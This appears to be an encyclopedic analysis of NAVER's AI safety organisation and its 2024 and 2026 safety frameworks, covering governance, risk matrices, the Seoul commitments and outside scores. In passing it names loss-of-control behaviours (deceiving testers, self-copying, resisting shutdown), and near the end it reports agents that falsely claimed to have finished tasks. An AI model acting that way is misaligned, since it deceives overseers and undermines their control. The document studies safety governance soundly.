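# NAVER's Future AI Center and the company's AI Safety Framework

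## The Future AI Center: origins, place in the company and successor

The Future AI Center was the unit responsible for AI safety research and AI ethics policy at NAVER, a South Korean internet company. NAVER opened it on 1 January 2024 under the AI researcher Ha Jung-woo, and it reported directly to the chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon. Ha left for a government post in June 2025. In March 2026 NAVER set up a different body, the AI Safety Center, which now handles AI safety across the company.

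NAVER was founded in 1999 and runs South Korea's leading search engine, along with businesses in online shopping, financial services, cloud computing and robotics. It reported 2025 sales of 12.04 trillion won, about $8.2 billion. Choi is in a second term as chief executive and, according to Fortune's *Choi Soo-yeon*, is trying to work AI into the company's core services. NAVER makes its own large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write and answer questions. The first, HyperCLOVA, came out in May 2021 with 204 billion parameters, the numbers in a model that are adjusted during training. OpenAI's GPT-3, released a year earlier, had 175 billion. Both parameter counts come from Ha (하, 2024), *초거대AI가 불러온 대변화와 우리의 대응전략*, a set of slides on very large AI models and how Korea should respond to them. The current family, HyperCLOVA X, centres on Korean, and NAVER offers it to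 consumers and businesses.

### Ethics principles and the consultation process

NAVER had a written policy on AI three years before it had the center. In 2021 the company drew up five AI Ethics Principles together with the Seoul National University AI Policy Initiative (SAPI), a university group that works on AI policy. Every employee who develops or uses AI must respect them, as NAVER explained in an account of its safety policies from December 2024. The company publishes the full text with a commentary, and NAVER asks roughly the following of a developer:

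1. Human-centred AI: treat AI as an everyday tool for people, put human values first, and keep correcting the system on the assumption that it will make mistakes.
2. Diversity: try to build AI that does not discriminate unjustly against anyone, where "unjustly" means without a reasonable justification.
3. Explainability and convenience: explain the service in terms that users understand, when they ask or when they need it. How much to explain depends on the context.
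4. Safety: design services that harm nobody, and watch for danger in design, in testing and after release. The commentary has threats to life and physical injury in mind.
5. Privacy and data security: try to protect users' privacy beyond what the law demands, and plan for data security at every stage.

The five principles impose loose obligations. In three of them (on diversity, explanation and privacy), NAVER promises only to "endeavor". None sets a threshold that a service must meet or names a person who decides whether a service complies. The safety principle also covers a narrow range of harms. It clearly applies to a chatbot that injures someone, but NAVER's policy did not address the concern that people might completely lose control of AI until the AI Safety Framework of June 2024, the company's procedure for assessing AI risk.

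To address the looseness of its principles, NAVER introduced CHEC (Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethical Considerations) in 2022 to apply them to individual services. The AI policy team meets with the people who plan and build a service, from the planning stage until after launch, to discuss its possible effects on society and what they might improve. These real cases are also meant to help the policy team make the principles more concrete. SAPI gives outside advice.

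Park Woo-chul, a NAVER lawyer, presented CHEC at the UN's Geneva office in December 2024. In the company's press release on the event (NAVER, 2024), Park explained the approach by saying that without an understanding of the situation on the ground, ethical principles "can become mere platitudes". The release contrasts CHEC with "unilateral inspections". Avoiding such inspections is probably a sensible way to get engineers to talk openly about a product's weak points, but it also makes CHEC advisory. NAVER's descriptions of the process mention no power to block a launch and no rule that a service team must follow the policy team's recommendations.

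Park was on the Policy and RM (risk management) Agenda team, not in the Future AI Center. So NAVER already had people working on AI ethics in its policy division when the center opened, and they continued that work.

### The founding in January 2024

In November 2023 NAVER took part in the first AI Safety Summit, a meeting in Britain where 28 governments, along with AI companies and researchers, discussed the dangers of the most advanced models. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon* reported on 3 January 2024, citing industry sources, that NAVER had created the center in a reorganisation two days earlier. Its tasks were to research technology for AI safety, develop policies on AI ethics, and work with NAVER's joint research centers. The newspaper also described a broader role that included advancing AI technology as well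 as its safety, and developing HyperCLOVA X as well as managing its risks.

NAVER was already doing safety research before the Future AI Center took over the field. In slides from April 2024, Ha claimed that the company had run a dedicated AI safety team since before safety became a barrier worldwide, and listed five research papers on safety, all from 2023. Work from before January 2024 should therefore not be credited to the center.

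Ha had been at NAVER since 2015. According to SEMICON Korea's speaker profile, *Jung-Woo Ha*, he earned a doctorate in computer science at Seoul National University, then worked as a research scientist at NAVER Labs and went on to lead Clova AI Research and NAVER AI Lab. When he took on the Future AI Center, he remained head of the AI Innovation Center at NAVER Cloud, the group's cloud computing company. The profile describes his responsibilities as long-term AI research and strategy for the global AI ecosystem.

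Ha was thus responsible both for advancing NAVER's AI and for finding out what was wrong with it. This had an advantage, because he knew the research and had the standing to get things changed, whereas engineers may ignore memos from a safety unit run by an outsider. But when a release date conflicts with a safety concern, somebody should argue for safety alone, and this arrangement did not guarantee that anybody would. On a slide about threats from generative AI, Ha listed technical flaws, deliberate misuse and loss of control, then added that the greatest threat of all was a lack of competitiveness in AI.

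The size of the center is uncertain. In a sentence that names both of Ha's posts, The Asia Business Daily said he "oversees AI strategy with a team of about 100 members". That figure could cover the center's staff alone or everyone under Ha in the two units. The second reading seems more likely, because the newspaper linked the figure to his strategy work and the center was two days old at the time. No known source confirms either reading.

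It is nearly as hard to say what the center itself produced. In an August 2024 post titled *NAVER's approach to AI safety*, NAVER (2024) called the unit "dedicated to AI safety research" and described collaboration with researchers abroad and work on trustworthy policy. The post also covers red teaming, or testing a model by deliberately provoking it into bad answers. NAVER's red team did this regularly in 14 areas, including hate speech, factual errors and copyright infringement, but NAVER did not say in the post whether the team belonged to the center. The center's role in the AI Safety Framework is also unclear. In its June 2024 announcement, NAVER presented the framework as the next step after the principles and CHEC and included a statement from Choi, but did not mention the center.

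### How a concern was meant to reach the board

The framework's governance chapter gave the center the first of three steps in handling a risk (NAVER, 2024). For example, if engineers worried that a new version of HyperCLOVA X could help somebody make a chemical weapon, the Future AI Center would bring the relevant teams together to discuss the risk "at the field level". A risk management working group would then decide whether to raise it with the board of directors. Finally, the board or its risk management committee would make the decision.

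The working group held most of the power below the board. The center could convene meetings, but the working group decided what the directors heard. The framework did not specify who sat in that group, how quickly it had to act, or what happened to concerns it dropped. The center also had no written right to go to the board on its own. Choi had no role in the sequence, even though the center reported to Choi. If the working group had turned Ha down, his position would presumably have allowed him to go directly to the chief executive, but the procedure did not provide for that.

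The working group's place in the company can only be inferred. Daum News' *Naver implements first 2024 organizational changes* (2024) reported that Yoo Bong-seok, the president of Policy and RM, would oversee both company policy and risk management. Yoo's responsibilities also included public relations, government affairs, legal affairs and personal information. A working group on risk management would fit naturally in that division, which also included Park's team. If it was there, a safety concern had to pass from Ha's side of the company to Yoo's before any director saw it.

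### The AI Safety Center and the three layers of 2026

Yoo's side of the company has since taken over. On 20 January 2026 NAVER announced that Yoo would join its top executives as Chief Corporate Responsibility Officer (CRO) on 1 February, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NAVER Appoints Three New C-Level Leaders to "Enhance AI Competitiveness"*. Digital Today reported that the post covers policy and risk management for the whole company. In March NAVER created the AI Safety Center inside the CRO's organisation.

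The new chain appears in ASF 2.0, which NAVER published in July 2026. The framework divides responsibility into three layers (NAVER, 2026). The first layer is the teams that run services and develop models, which apply the framework under the AI Safety Center's guidance. The second is the CRO, the risk management working group and the AI Safety Center. The Center gathers the views of different departments, trains staff and supports the service teams. The third is the board, which still makes the final decisions through its risk management committee.

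For the engineers worried about chemical weapons, safety is now explicitly part of the job. NAVER's 2024 description of governance began with the center, while its 2026 description begins with the people who build and run the product. The engineers also have a permanent point of contact in an enlarged version of CHEC, which covers safety as well as ethics. How a concern reaches the board is less clear than it was under the 2024 framework, in which the working group decided what went to the board. ASF 2.0 lists the working group beside the CRO's name but gives it no task of its own, and NAVER does not explain who in the second layer sends a matter upwards, or on what grounds.

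The change has mixed effects on the center's independence. NAVER now writes that the AI Safety Center "maintains its independence", a promise absent from the 2024 governance chapter. The center also stands outside the research and strategy organisation that Ha ran alongside its predecessor, so its immediate superior is no longer also responsible for advancing the company's AI. This is an improvement, at least on the organisation chart. But NAVER does not explain what the independence consists of. ASF 2.0 provides no separate budget for the center, no protection against dismissal for its head and no right to approach the board without the CRO. The new arrangement also replaces one possible conflict of interest with another. The executive above the center is responsible for company policy and corporate risk, and in 2024 also ran public relations and government affairs. That executive has good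 reason to avoid a scandal, often by fixing a problem but sometimes by keeping quiet about it.

The center is also further from the chief executive, since the 2024 unit reported directly to Choi and the 2026 unit reports through the CRO. How much this weakens the center depends on Yoo. A committed CRO with a seat among the top executives may do more for safety than a direct line to a busy chief executive, but a CRO who disagrees with the center can stop a concern at the second layer. The working group is also in the CRO's part of the structure, so the same executive now oversees both the people who raise concerns and the group that used to choose which concerns reached the board.

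NAVER has not made clear who heads the AI Safety Center. Song Dae-seop presented ASF 2.0 at a forum in Seoul in July 2026. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) gives Song's title as AI Safety Policy Leader, which may or may not be the same post as head of the center. In September, the company released an *AI Safety Progress Report* on how it had applied the framework to its services, according to *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개* (Jeong [정], 2026).

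### What became of the Future AI Center

On 15 June 2025 President Lee Jae-myung appointed Ha as the government's first senior presidential secretary for AI. A photo caption in the Korea Times' *Korea names inaugural senior secretary for AI* (2025) identified him as head of NAVER's AI Innovation Center and did not mention the Future AI Center. The omission is weak evidence that he had already given up his post there. He still held it on 6 December 2024, when NAVER's press release about the Geneva event quoted him under that title.

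No known source names anyone who led the center after Ha, or says whether NAVER dissolved it, renamed it or merged it into another unit in the nearly nine months before the AI Safety Center opened. ASF 2.0 does not mention the Future AI Center, even in the passage on how the governance structure developed.

The best clue to what happened to the Future AI Center is the 2024 framework, which NAVER still offers for download. Its cover now names the AI Safety Center as the body that manages the document, though the governance chapter still assigns the first step to the Future AI Center. The newer unit has evidently taken over the document. A simple change of name seems unlikely, because NAVER says it "established" the AI Safety Center and placed it under a different executive. The Future AI Center may have been absorbed, or it may have closed quietly after Ha's departure, with the policy division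 taking its place. In either case, only part of its work has an obvious successor. The Future AI Center was supposed to do research as well as policy, but NAVER's description of the AI Safety Center covers guidance, training and risk management, with no research programme.

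## How the AI Safety Framework assesses risk, in its 2024 and 2026 versions

The June 2024 framework covers AI models and addresses two risks, that people lose control of AI and that somebody misuses it. ASF 2.0, which NAVER published on 7 July 2026, covers the services the company builds from models, such as search and shopping assistants, and the harm these might do to users and others.

### Loss of control: the assessment scale

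By loss of control NAVER means "severe disempowerment of the human species", a future in which people can no longer influence AI systems. Ordinary automation does not count. To watch for this risk, the company sorts AI into three levels of technology:

- **Hyperscale AI** covers very large AI systems. It has no review cycle.
- **Frontier AI** covers the most capable systems that exist now or will exist within a few years. NAVER aims to review these every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold.
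- **Future AI** covers systems that nobody has built yet. NAVER will decide on a schedule once it knows what they can do.

Performance is hard to express as one number, so NAVER uses training compute as a proxy for it, reasoning that bigger models are usually more capable.

As an example with invented figures, suppose NAVER reviews a model on 1 March and the next regular review is due on 1 June. The model took 1 × 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train. If the company finishes a new model in April that took 7 × 10²⁴ operations, the sevenfold increase means that the new model gets a review straight away. With only a fourfold increase, to 4 × 10²⁴ operations, the review could wait until June.

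The sixfold rule therefore never brings a review forward by more than three months, and the quarterly schedule mostly determines when reviews happen. Three months is still long enough to release a product. It is also unclear what NAVER compares a new model with. Suppose the April model took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and another, in May, took 16 × 10²⁴. The May model took sixteen times as many operations as the one NAVER last reviewed, but only four times as many as the April model. In the Korean text, NAVER writes of capability six times higher than "before", which fits either comparison.

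Training compute also misses some gains in capability. Developers can make a model more capable with better data or training methods, or by giving it tools and more time to work on each answer. A model trained with 2.5 times the compute and a method three times as efficient is roughly equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in scale, but its measured compute rises only 2.5-fold. NAVER writes that compute "can" serve as an indicator, so its reviewers are free to use something else, but the framework does not name an alternative.

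A bigger problem is that NAVER schedules reviews for this risk but never explains what they measure. The framework lists no tests for whether a model deceives its testers, copies itself to other computers or resists shutdown. It also doesn't describe any result that would make NAVER stop training a model or hold back its release.

NAVER's own models may not be subject to the review. The company defines frontier AI by the highest capabilities available and sets no compute threshold or test score for the category. HyperCLOVA X is not among the world's most capable models, and in the same document NAVER calls its Korean-centred model "hyperscale", the level with no review cycle. Read strictly, the scale could exempt everything NAVER makes. The company surely did not intend that, and "frontier" presumably includes the best model NAVER has at the time, but NAVER should have stated this in the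 document.

NAVER sounds less worried about loss of control in Korean than in English. In the English text, it uses the scale to examine whether the risk grows as AI advances. In the Korean text, it says the risk does not rise continuously with performance, adds that some people think it could arise in highly advanced systems, and gives society's concern as the reason for the reviews. There is still a decent case for triggering reviews by performance, because a risk that stays flat for years and then jumps is a good reason to check after every large gain in performance, though the check only helps if the reviewers know what to look for.

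### Misuse: four cells and a ban

For misuse NAVER uses a matrix with two questions. Is the system for general use, or for a special field where the stakes are high? And how much does it need safety guardrails, meaning technical or policy measures that limit what it can do? Each combination has its own rule:

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| **General purpose** | Low risk: deploy the system and monitor it afterwards | Risk identified: withhold the system until further safety measures reduce the risk |
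| **Special purpose** | Risk identified: open the system only to authorised users | High risk: do not deploy |

NAVER's one example of a special purpose differs between the English and Korean texts. In the English PDF, it is "biochemical weaponization", which makes no sense in the bottom-left cell, since nobody would license customers to use a weapons-making system. In the Korean text and NAVER's June 2024 press release, it is the development of biochemical substances, a lawful field with some dangerous areas, where it makes sense to admit only qualified people.

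Suppose NAVER builds a model to help drug companies design molecules, which is a special purpose. In testing, staff find that it will also suggest ways to make a nerve agent, so its need for guardrails is high and NAVER may not deploy it. The developers then retrain the model to refuse such requests, and the next round of tests goes well. Its need for guardrails is now low, and NAVER can offer it to qualified researchers. An ordinary chatbot with the same knowledge of nerve agents would start in the top-right cell. NAVER would have to keep the dangerous ability out of the public's reach before releasing the chatbot, and would keep monitoring the chatbot afterwards.

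As the example shows, "do not deploy" need not be permanent. The cell has no "until" in it, unlike the one above, but NAVER can still add safeguards and assess the system again. In the press release, NAVER said it would not deploy systems that need extensive safety measures, whatever their purpose, until it had reduced the risk enough. This policy is reasonable, but its effect depends on who decides that the risk is now low, and on what evidence.

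In the English version of the framework, teams from across the company "calculate the probability of risks"; in the Korean version, they only identify risks and assess whether they could occur. Neither version defines the difference between a low and a high need for guardrails. The four-cell matrix also covers only deployment, so NAVER could follow all of its rules even if someone stole a dangerous model before its release or an employee misused it inside the company.

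### Why NAVER moved from models to services

NAVER gives three reasons for the 2026 version. First, its business strategy, "On-Service AI", is to build AI into existing products, and the same model can carry different risks in different products. A wrong answer about medicine could hurt someone, while one about the weather is a nuisance. Second, the company's services now combine large and small models, some of them from outside NAVER, instead of running on one large language model. The combination can create problems that testing each model separately would miss. Third, the AI Basic Act, South Korea's framework law on AI, took effect in January 2026.

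NAVER understates its point about outside models. A company that buys access to another company's model often doesn't know how much compute was used to train it, so the sixfold rule would have been useless for a growing share of what NAVER offers. These are all reasons to add checks on services, but they don't justify dropping checks on models, because a dangerous ability in a model can appear in every service that uses it.

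### The nine kinds of risk in ASF 2.0

NAVER's ASF 2.0 starts by sorting risks into nine kinds. Each pairs one of three groups to protect (users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") with one of three harms (threats to life and physical safety, loss of economic value, and unjust discrimination). NAVER gives no examples, so those below are invented.

| | Life and physical safety | Economic value | Unjust discrimination |
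|---|---|---|---|
| **Users** | A health answer recommends a dangerous dose | A shopping agent buys the wrong product | An assistant gives worse answers to people who write in dialect |
| **Members of society** | A user gets help with making a weapon | A user gets help with writing scam messages | An answer spreads a slur about a minority |
| **AI service ecosystem** | Hard to fill | A shopping agent hides honest sellers from buyers | A shopping agent favours sellers from one region |

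One cell is hard to fill because NAVER does not define the ecosystem. The term presumably means the sellers, creators and other businesses that depend on the company's services. But in explaining the first value, NAVER promises to protect the lives of "users and the public" and leaves the ecosystem out, so its reasoning seems less systematic than the grid suggests.

The taxonomy has more serious gaps. NAVER says it derived the three values from its ethics principles, one of which covers privacy and data security, but privacy has no column. A leaked medical record might loosely count as economic harm, and political disinformation is at least as hard to place.

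Loss of control doesn't fit the taxonomy either. NAVER writes that it built the taxonomy on the misuse risks of the 2024 framework, and does not mention loss of control, the other half of that framework's risks. The 2024 definition concerned people losing influence over AI. That can happen before anyone is hurt, so a list of harms is poorly suited to detecting it, although a resulting catastrophe could be classified under the lives of members of society.

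### The impact matrix

Once a team knows which risks a service might pose, it uses a second matrix to decide how much to do about them. The team first checks whether the service belongs to a special domain, which NAVER defines as the areas of "high-impact AI" under the AI Basic Act. All other services are in the general domain, and for these the team considers how widely people will use them.

| Kind of service | Rating | What NAVER does |
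|---|---|---|
| Special domain, high impact | High risk | Assesses the impact before launch and continues safety evaluations afterwards |
| Special domain, low impact | Notable risk | Sets up suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain, broad scope | Notable risk | Sets up suitable safety measures in advance, allowing for use across diverse purposes |
| General domain, narrow scope | Low risk | Sets up safety measures, then responds to problems and improves the service after launch |

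The matrix has columns for high and low impact, but in the general domain NAVER lists only one action for broad services and one for narrow ones. Under the matrix, a service with many users and little potential for harm, such as a weather summary on the search page, is therefore a notable risk, like every other broad service. NAVER does not discuss this case in the accompanying text, but it seems to assume that impact grows with the number of users, so that a broad service is never low-impact.

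The opposite case, a service for a few hundred specialists, is more worrying. The matrix rates it as low risk because its scope is narrow, but in the text NAVER puts any general-domain service with a high expected impact in the middle category. A team that used only the matrix could launch a dangerous niche product and plan to fix the problems later.

The drug-design model from earlier is such a product. Under the 2024 framework, NAVER could not deploy it while it still helped with nerve agents. Under ASF 2.0, NAVER's obligations depend first on whether the AI Basic Act treats the model's field as high-impact. If so, NAVER must assess the model before launch and keep evaluating it. If not, the model is a general-domain service with few users, and NAVER must set up "suitable" safety measures. ASF 2.0 does not ban deployment in either case, and it no longer requires that only qualified people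 use the system.

### Safety evaluation and CHEC 2.0

The safety evaluation comes closest to a barrier. NAVER checks whether a service works as intended and whether it produces harmful or inaccurate output, then decides whether it meets the company's safety standards. A service that fails would presumably not launch, or not in that form, but NAVER does not include the standards in ASF 2.0 or specify what happens after a failure. It does promise to take advice from independent outside experts on evaluations and important decisions, whereas the 2024 framework mentioned only a general aim of working with experts.

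Evaluations continue after launch, and NAVER uses complaints and feedback from users to find problems it missed. It also promises a clearly visible notice where mistaking AI output for real content could harm users.

CHEC 2.0 is the process meant to put all this into practice. In 2024 NAVER said it would build the safety framework into CHEC, and the new version does so. Service teams and the AI Safety Center go through the taxonomy, the matrix and the evaluation together, and any new kind of risk they find goes into the taxonomy. NAVER also uses CHEC 2.0 to track where it uses AI across all its services. This may be the most useful part, since a company cannot assess a system it doesn't know it is using.

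ASF 2.0 is better than the 2024 framework in several ways. The 2024 version offered little to a team building a shopping assistant, which is most likely to fail by giving bad advice or unfair rankings. ASF 2.0 gives that team a list of people to consider and a point in the schedule at which to consider them. But it is worse for the most extreme risks, because it lacks the earlier version's loss-of-control category, quarterly review, sixfold trigger and instruction not to deploy.

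NAVER may come back to some of this. At the end of ASF 2.0, it notes that AI agents now reason and act by themselves within limits that users set, and it promises to examine risks that "need to be newly defined". Losing control of an agent, a risk NAVER had already defined in 2024, would be an obvious candidate.

### Whether the 2024 rules still apply

NAVER has not announced that it repealed the 2024 framework. In ASF 2.0, the company calls the older text "ASF Beta" and describes it as a framework for frontier models.

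The cover of the downloadable PDF now names the AI Safety Center, so someone has edited the file since March 2026, but the rules do not seem to have changed. Its assessment scale and misuse matrix, including the sixfold trigger and the ban on deployment, match those in the English version that NAVER (2024) posted on the blog of its Clova AI division on 7 August 2024. The PDF also has a closing chapter of plans, but the main one, to develop sovereign AI (AI that a country builds and controls itself) with foreign partners, was already in the June 2024 press release.

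The new cover may mean that the rules are in force, because a company has little reason to assign a manager to a document it no longer uses. It could equally be a routine administrative update. Press accounts of the launch suggest that the rules were replaced. Lee called ASF 2.0 an updated version of the original. Performance triggered the early reviews, and 박 (2026), in *이용자 보호로 개념 확장…네이버, 'AI 안전성 체계 2.0' 공개*, a ZDNet Korea article on the launch, reported that NAVER had split a single performance-based criterion into context, use case and impact.

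Most likely, NAVER has absorbed the misuse rules into ASF 2.0 without the ban, and the loss-of-control reviews have either lapsed or continue without being made public. On a three-month cycle, NAVER should have completed about eight reviews between the two publications, but ASF 2.0 does not report the outcome of any.

### AI Tab and the Progress Report

AI Tab, launched in June 2026, is the first service that NAVER has publicly linked to CHEC 2.0. Lee (2026), in *If You Don't Know, Just Ask*, described it as a search service that works as an agent, helping users find information and then act on it. NAVER told reporters that it had checked AI Tab's safety at every stage from design to launch, and that it would keep checking this and other services. NAVER launched AI Tab before it published ASF 2.0, so it was evidently using the process before announcing it. Neither Lee nor 박 reported what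 the review found or whether NAVER changed anything because of it.

AI Tab would also be a good test of the impact matrix. It belongs in the "notable risk" row because it is a general search tool with a mass audience. But NAVER plans to extend it to health and property in the second half of 2026, and health questions may bring part of the service into the special domain. ASF 2.0 has no rule for a service that falls only partly in the special domain. NAVER could apply the stricter treatment to all of AI Tab or only to the health answers, but the second option works only if the system can reliably identify health questions.

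The *AI Safety Progress Report* followed on 16 September 2026. NAVER broke risk down into 110 items and ran 10,000 checks, according to the headline of an article in the Korean business daily 이데일리, *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026). A list of 110 risks is much more specific than nine cells, and a team could test against it.

The 10,000 checks are harder to interpret, because their number shows how much testing NAVER did but not how safe its services are. Safety depends on how many checks failed, how hard the questions were and what NAVER fixed afterwards. Spread evenly, 10,000 checks come to about 91 for each risk. Even if 91 independent random trials produced no failures, the usual statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) would allow a true failure rate of up to about 3.3%, at 95% confidence. NAVER's services have tens of millions of users, so even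 a failure rate below that limit could affect many people. If NAVER also divided the checks among several services, there would be fewer for each risk in each service and the uncertainty would be larger.

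## The Seoul commitments, work with the Korean government and outside assessments

On 21 May 2024, NAVER signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, the follow-up to the previous year's meeting in Britain. By signing, it promised several governments that it would write a safety framework, and it published the 2024 framework a month later. Outsiders can therefore compare the framework with NAVER's commitments.

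### What NAVER signed in May 2024

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the summit, and the British government published the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that sixteen companies signed at the summit and four more joined later. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

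Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* names NAVER among the signatories and sets out the main promises. NAVER's two frameworks measure up to them as follows:

| Promise | 2024 framework | ASF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks at every stage of an AI system's life | Partly: regular reviews, but no description of the tests | Partly: evaluations before and after launch, of services rather than models |
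| Set thresholds for unacceptable risk | No: the "need for guardrails" has no definition | No: NAVER refers to safety standards but does not include them |
| Explain how mitigations will keep risk below the thresholds | Barely: limits on users and on special abilities | Barely: "suitable" measures |
| Do not develop or deploy a system if mitigation is not enough | Half: a ban on deployment only | No |
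| Be transparent about the approach | Partly: a public framework, but no results | Partly: a public framework and a progress report |

The missing thresholds matter most, because the promises about mitigation and deployment both depend on them. A threshold has to describe something a model can do or a harm it might cause. Amazon's framework, for instance, sets one at a model that would let a non-expert reliably produce and use a chemical or biological weapon. People can disagree about whether a given model meets that threshold, but the criterion is clear. NAVER's sixfold rule can't serve as such a threshold, because it only triggers a review.

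Both versions also omit the promise not to *develop* a dangerous system. If ASF 2.0 has replaced the 2024 framework, as seems likely, NAVER no longer has a published rule that matches even half of this promise. The company has not said that it withdrew from the commitments, so it presumably still owes such a rule.

NAVER published its framework about eight months before the deadline. Six other signatories, including the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, still had not published one when the safety organisation SaferAI checked for the assessment described below.

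On 22 May, the second day of the summit, NAVER signed a broader document, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024). In it, technology companies endorsed safety, innovation and inclusivity, and acknowledged a responsibility to foster the AI industry. According to Asia Economy's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'*, the pledge also covers cooperation with AI safety institutes and measures to identify AI-generated content. NAVER acted on the latter in July 2024 by joining the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops technical standards for showing where content came from. NAVER says it was the first Korean company to join.

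### SaferAI's assessment: eleventh of twelve

The most detailed outside assessment of the framework comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve companies that had published frameworks under the Seoul commitments. NAVER came eleventh with 10%, ahead of only the Canadian company Cohere, which got 8%. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. The assessment covers the 2024 framework because ASF 2.0 did not exist yet.

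The researchers took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They marked each criterion from 0% (no mention at all) to 100%, weighted the marks, and averaged them across four equally important areas:

| Area | NAVER | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 7% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
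| Treating risks | 8% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 17% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |

NAVER did well on two criteria. It scored 90% for how often it reviews models because it gave both a three-month schedule and a performance trigger; only Anthropic scored higher. It also scored 90% for the board's role in final decisions, the same as OpenAI. Under the study's weights, these two scores account for about 3.4 percentage points of NAVER's 10% total.

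Both scores look generous, given the gaps in the reviews and the working group's control over what reached the board. But Stelling and colleagues score whether a framework contains a commitment, and acknowledge that they can't judge the quality of the process behind it.

They also gave NAVER 10% on one criterion for risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model could lead to harm. The score was partly for a promise to calculate probabilities, which appears only in the English text and may have been added by the translator.

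The zero scores are easier to defend, because NAVER described no security measures against model theft, no outside check on its evaluations, no internal audit and no protection for employees who report problems. It also made no commitment to share evaluation results with the public or the authorities. The Future AI Center scored 25% as a body that might advise management and 10% as one that might challenge it, which is about right given its limited powers.

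ASF 2.0 would probably not score much higher. NAVER would lose about 1.1 points for having no fixed review schedule. The study gives up to 0.8 points for an executive who oversees risk management, and NAVER might get some of them for its CRO. The promise to consult independent experts could add a little more, but removing the deployment ban would count against NAVER.

### The case for NAVER

NAVER has made no known public reply to the score, but it could reasonably object that the researchers read only the frameworks, so its red teaming and its consultations under CHEC counted only if the framework described them. Stelling and colleagues admit that this may underrate companies that have good practices but document little of them. They respond that companies ought to document these practices publicly, so a low score probably still means that the framework describes inadequate risk management.

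The benchmark is also very demanding. A company that copied its competitors' best answer to every criterion would score only 51%. SaferAI also has some interest in the results, since it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this, and it barely affects NAVER's position near the bottom.

A better argument is that NAVER's models pose less frontier risk. If HyperCLOVA X can't help a would-be poisoner more than a stronger model that anyone can download, elaborate defences against theft would waste money. The study applies the same criteria to NAVER as to OpenAI, without allowing for this possibility.

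The argument is reasonable, but it needs evidence. Safety researchers call it an inability argument, in which the developer tests a model for dangerous abilities and shows that it lacks them. NAVER's framework contains no such test result. The argument also doesn't cover the outside models in NAVER's services. NAVER chose to sign commitments about frontier AI, and it could have said at the time that its models fell short of the frontier and explained what it would do if that changed.

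### Assessments without a score for NAVER

METR includes NAVER among the twelve companies in its comparison of AI safety policies and links to NAVER's document in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published policies. The comparison describes what the policies have in common but does not grade them, so inclusion confirms only that NAVER published one.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies, but NAVER is not among them. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index covers matters beyond safety frameworks, such as current harms, and might have given NAVER credit for work that SaferAI ignored. The institute does grade developers outside the United States and China, including Mistral. NAVER's absence is not a judgment of its safety, but it means that one of the best-known public comparisons puts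 no pressure on the company.

### The Korean AI Safety Institute

The Korean AI Safety Institute could test NAVER's models directly instead of reading its documents. It opened on 27 November 2024 as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research organisation, and tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026. In May 2026 it published a list of the models and the items tested, without results, according to ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (2026).

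The newspaper's account does not mention a NAVER model, so it is unclear whether the institute tested one. Its domestic example is Kanana, a model from NAVER's rival Kakao. The institute evaluated Kanana with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards and testing body, and presented this as the country's first AI safety evaluation. ZDNet Korea reported that outsiders did not know the safety ratings or detailed figures for most of the other models. So even if HyperCLOVA X was on the list, that would show only that it was tested.

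In an interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, the institute's head, Kim Myung-joo, said it had evaluated models in the state's foundation model project. It had also taken part in assessments for Kakao and the National Assembly before they deployed AI systems. Kim did not mention NAVER. The institute provides evidence to companies and the government, who decide how to act on it, but it cannot approve or stop a release. It also has no right to see a model before launch. Kim said companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to run a test, so it needs to secure access through diplomacy and new rules.

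This arrangement suits a company that would rather not be tested, but NAVER could also benefit from it. In June 2026 Kim promised to publish as much as possible about future evaluations unless the company involved objects, though some models may stay anonymous. NAVER could ask the institute to test HyperCLOVA X for dangerous abilities and agree to publication under its name. A good result would be much stronger evidence than another framework that NAVER's models pose little frontier risk.

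Korean tests would be especially useful. Kim noted that the same model can get different safety results in Korean and in English, so a foreign evaluation may miss problems that Korean users would meet. The institute's work on agents is also relevant now that NAVER has launched AI Tab. In a joint study with Singapore's safety institute, agents that were good at their tasks still mishandled sensitive data, and some claimed to have finished a job when they had not run the necessary tools.

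NAVER may already be getting more outside scrutiny than it did in 2024. Newsway's *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로···네카오 대응은* reported in October 2026 that NAVER and Kakao were combining their own assessments with external checks. The usefulness of the external checks depends on who does them and whether they may publish their findings.

### What the AI Basic Act requires

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the AI Basic Act is binding. Three groups of duties in it could apply to NAVER.

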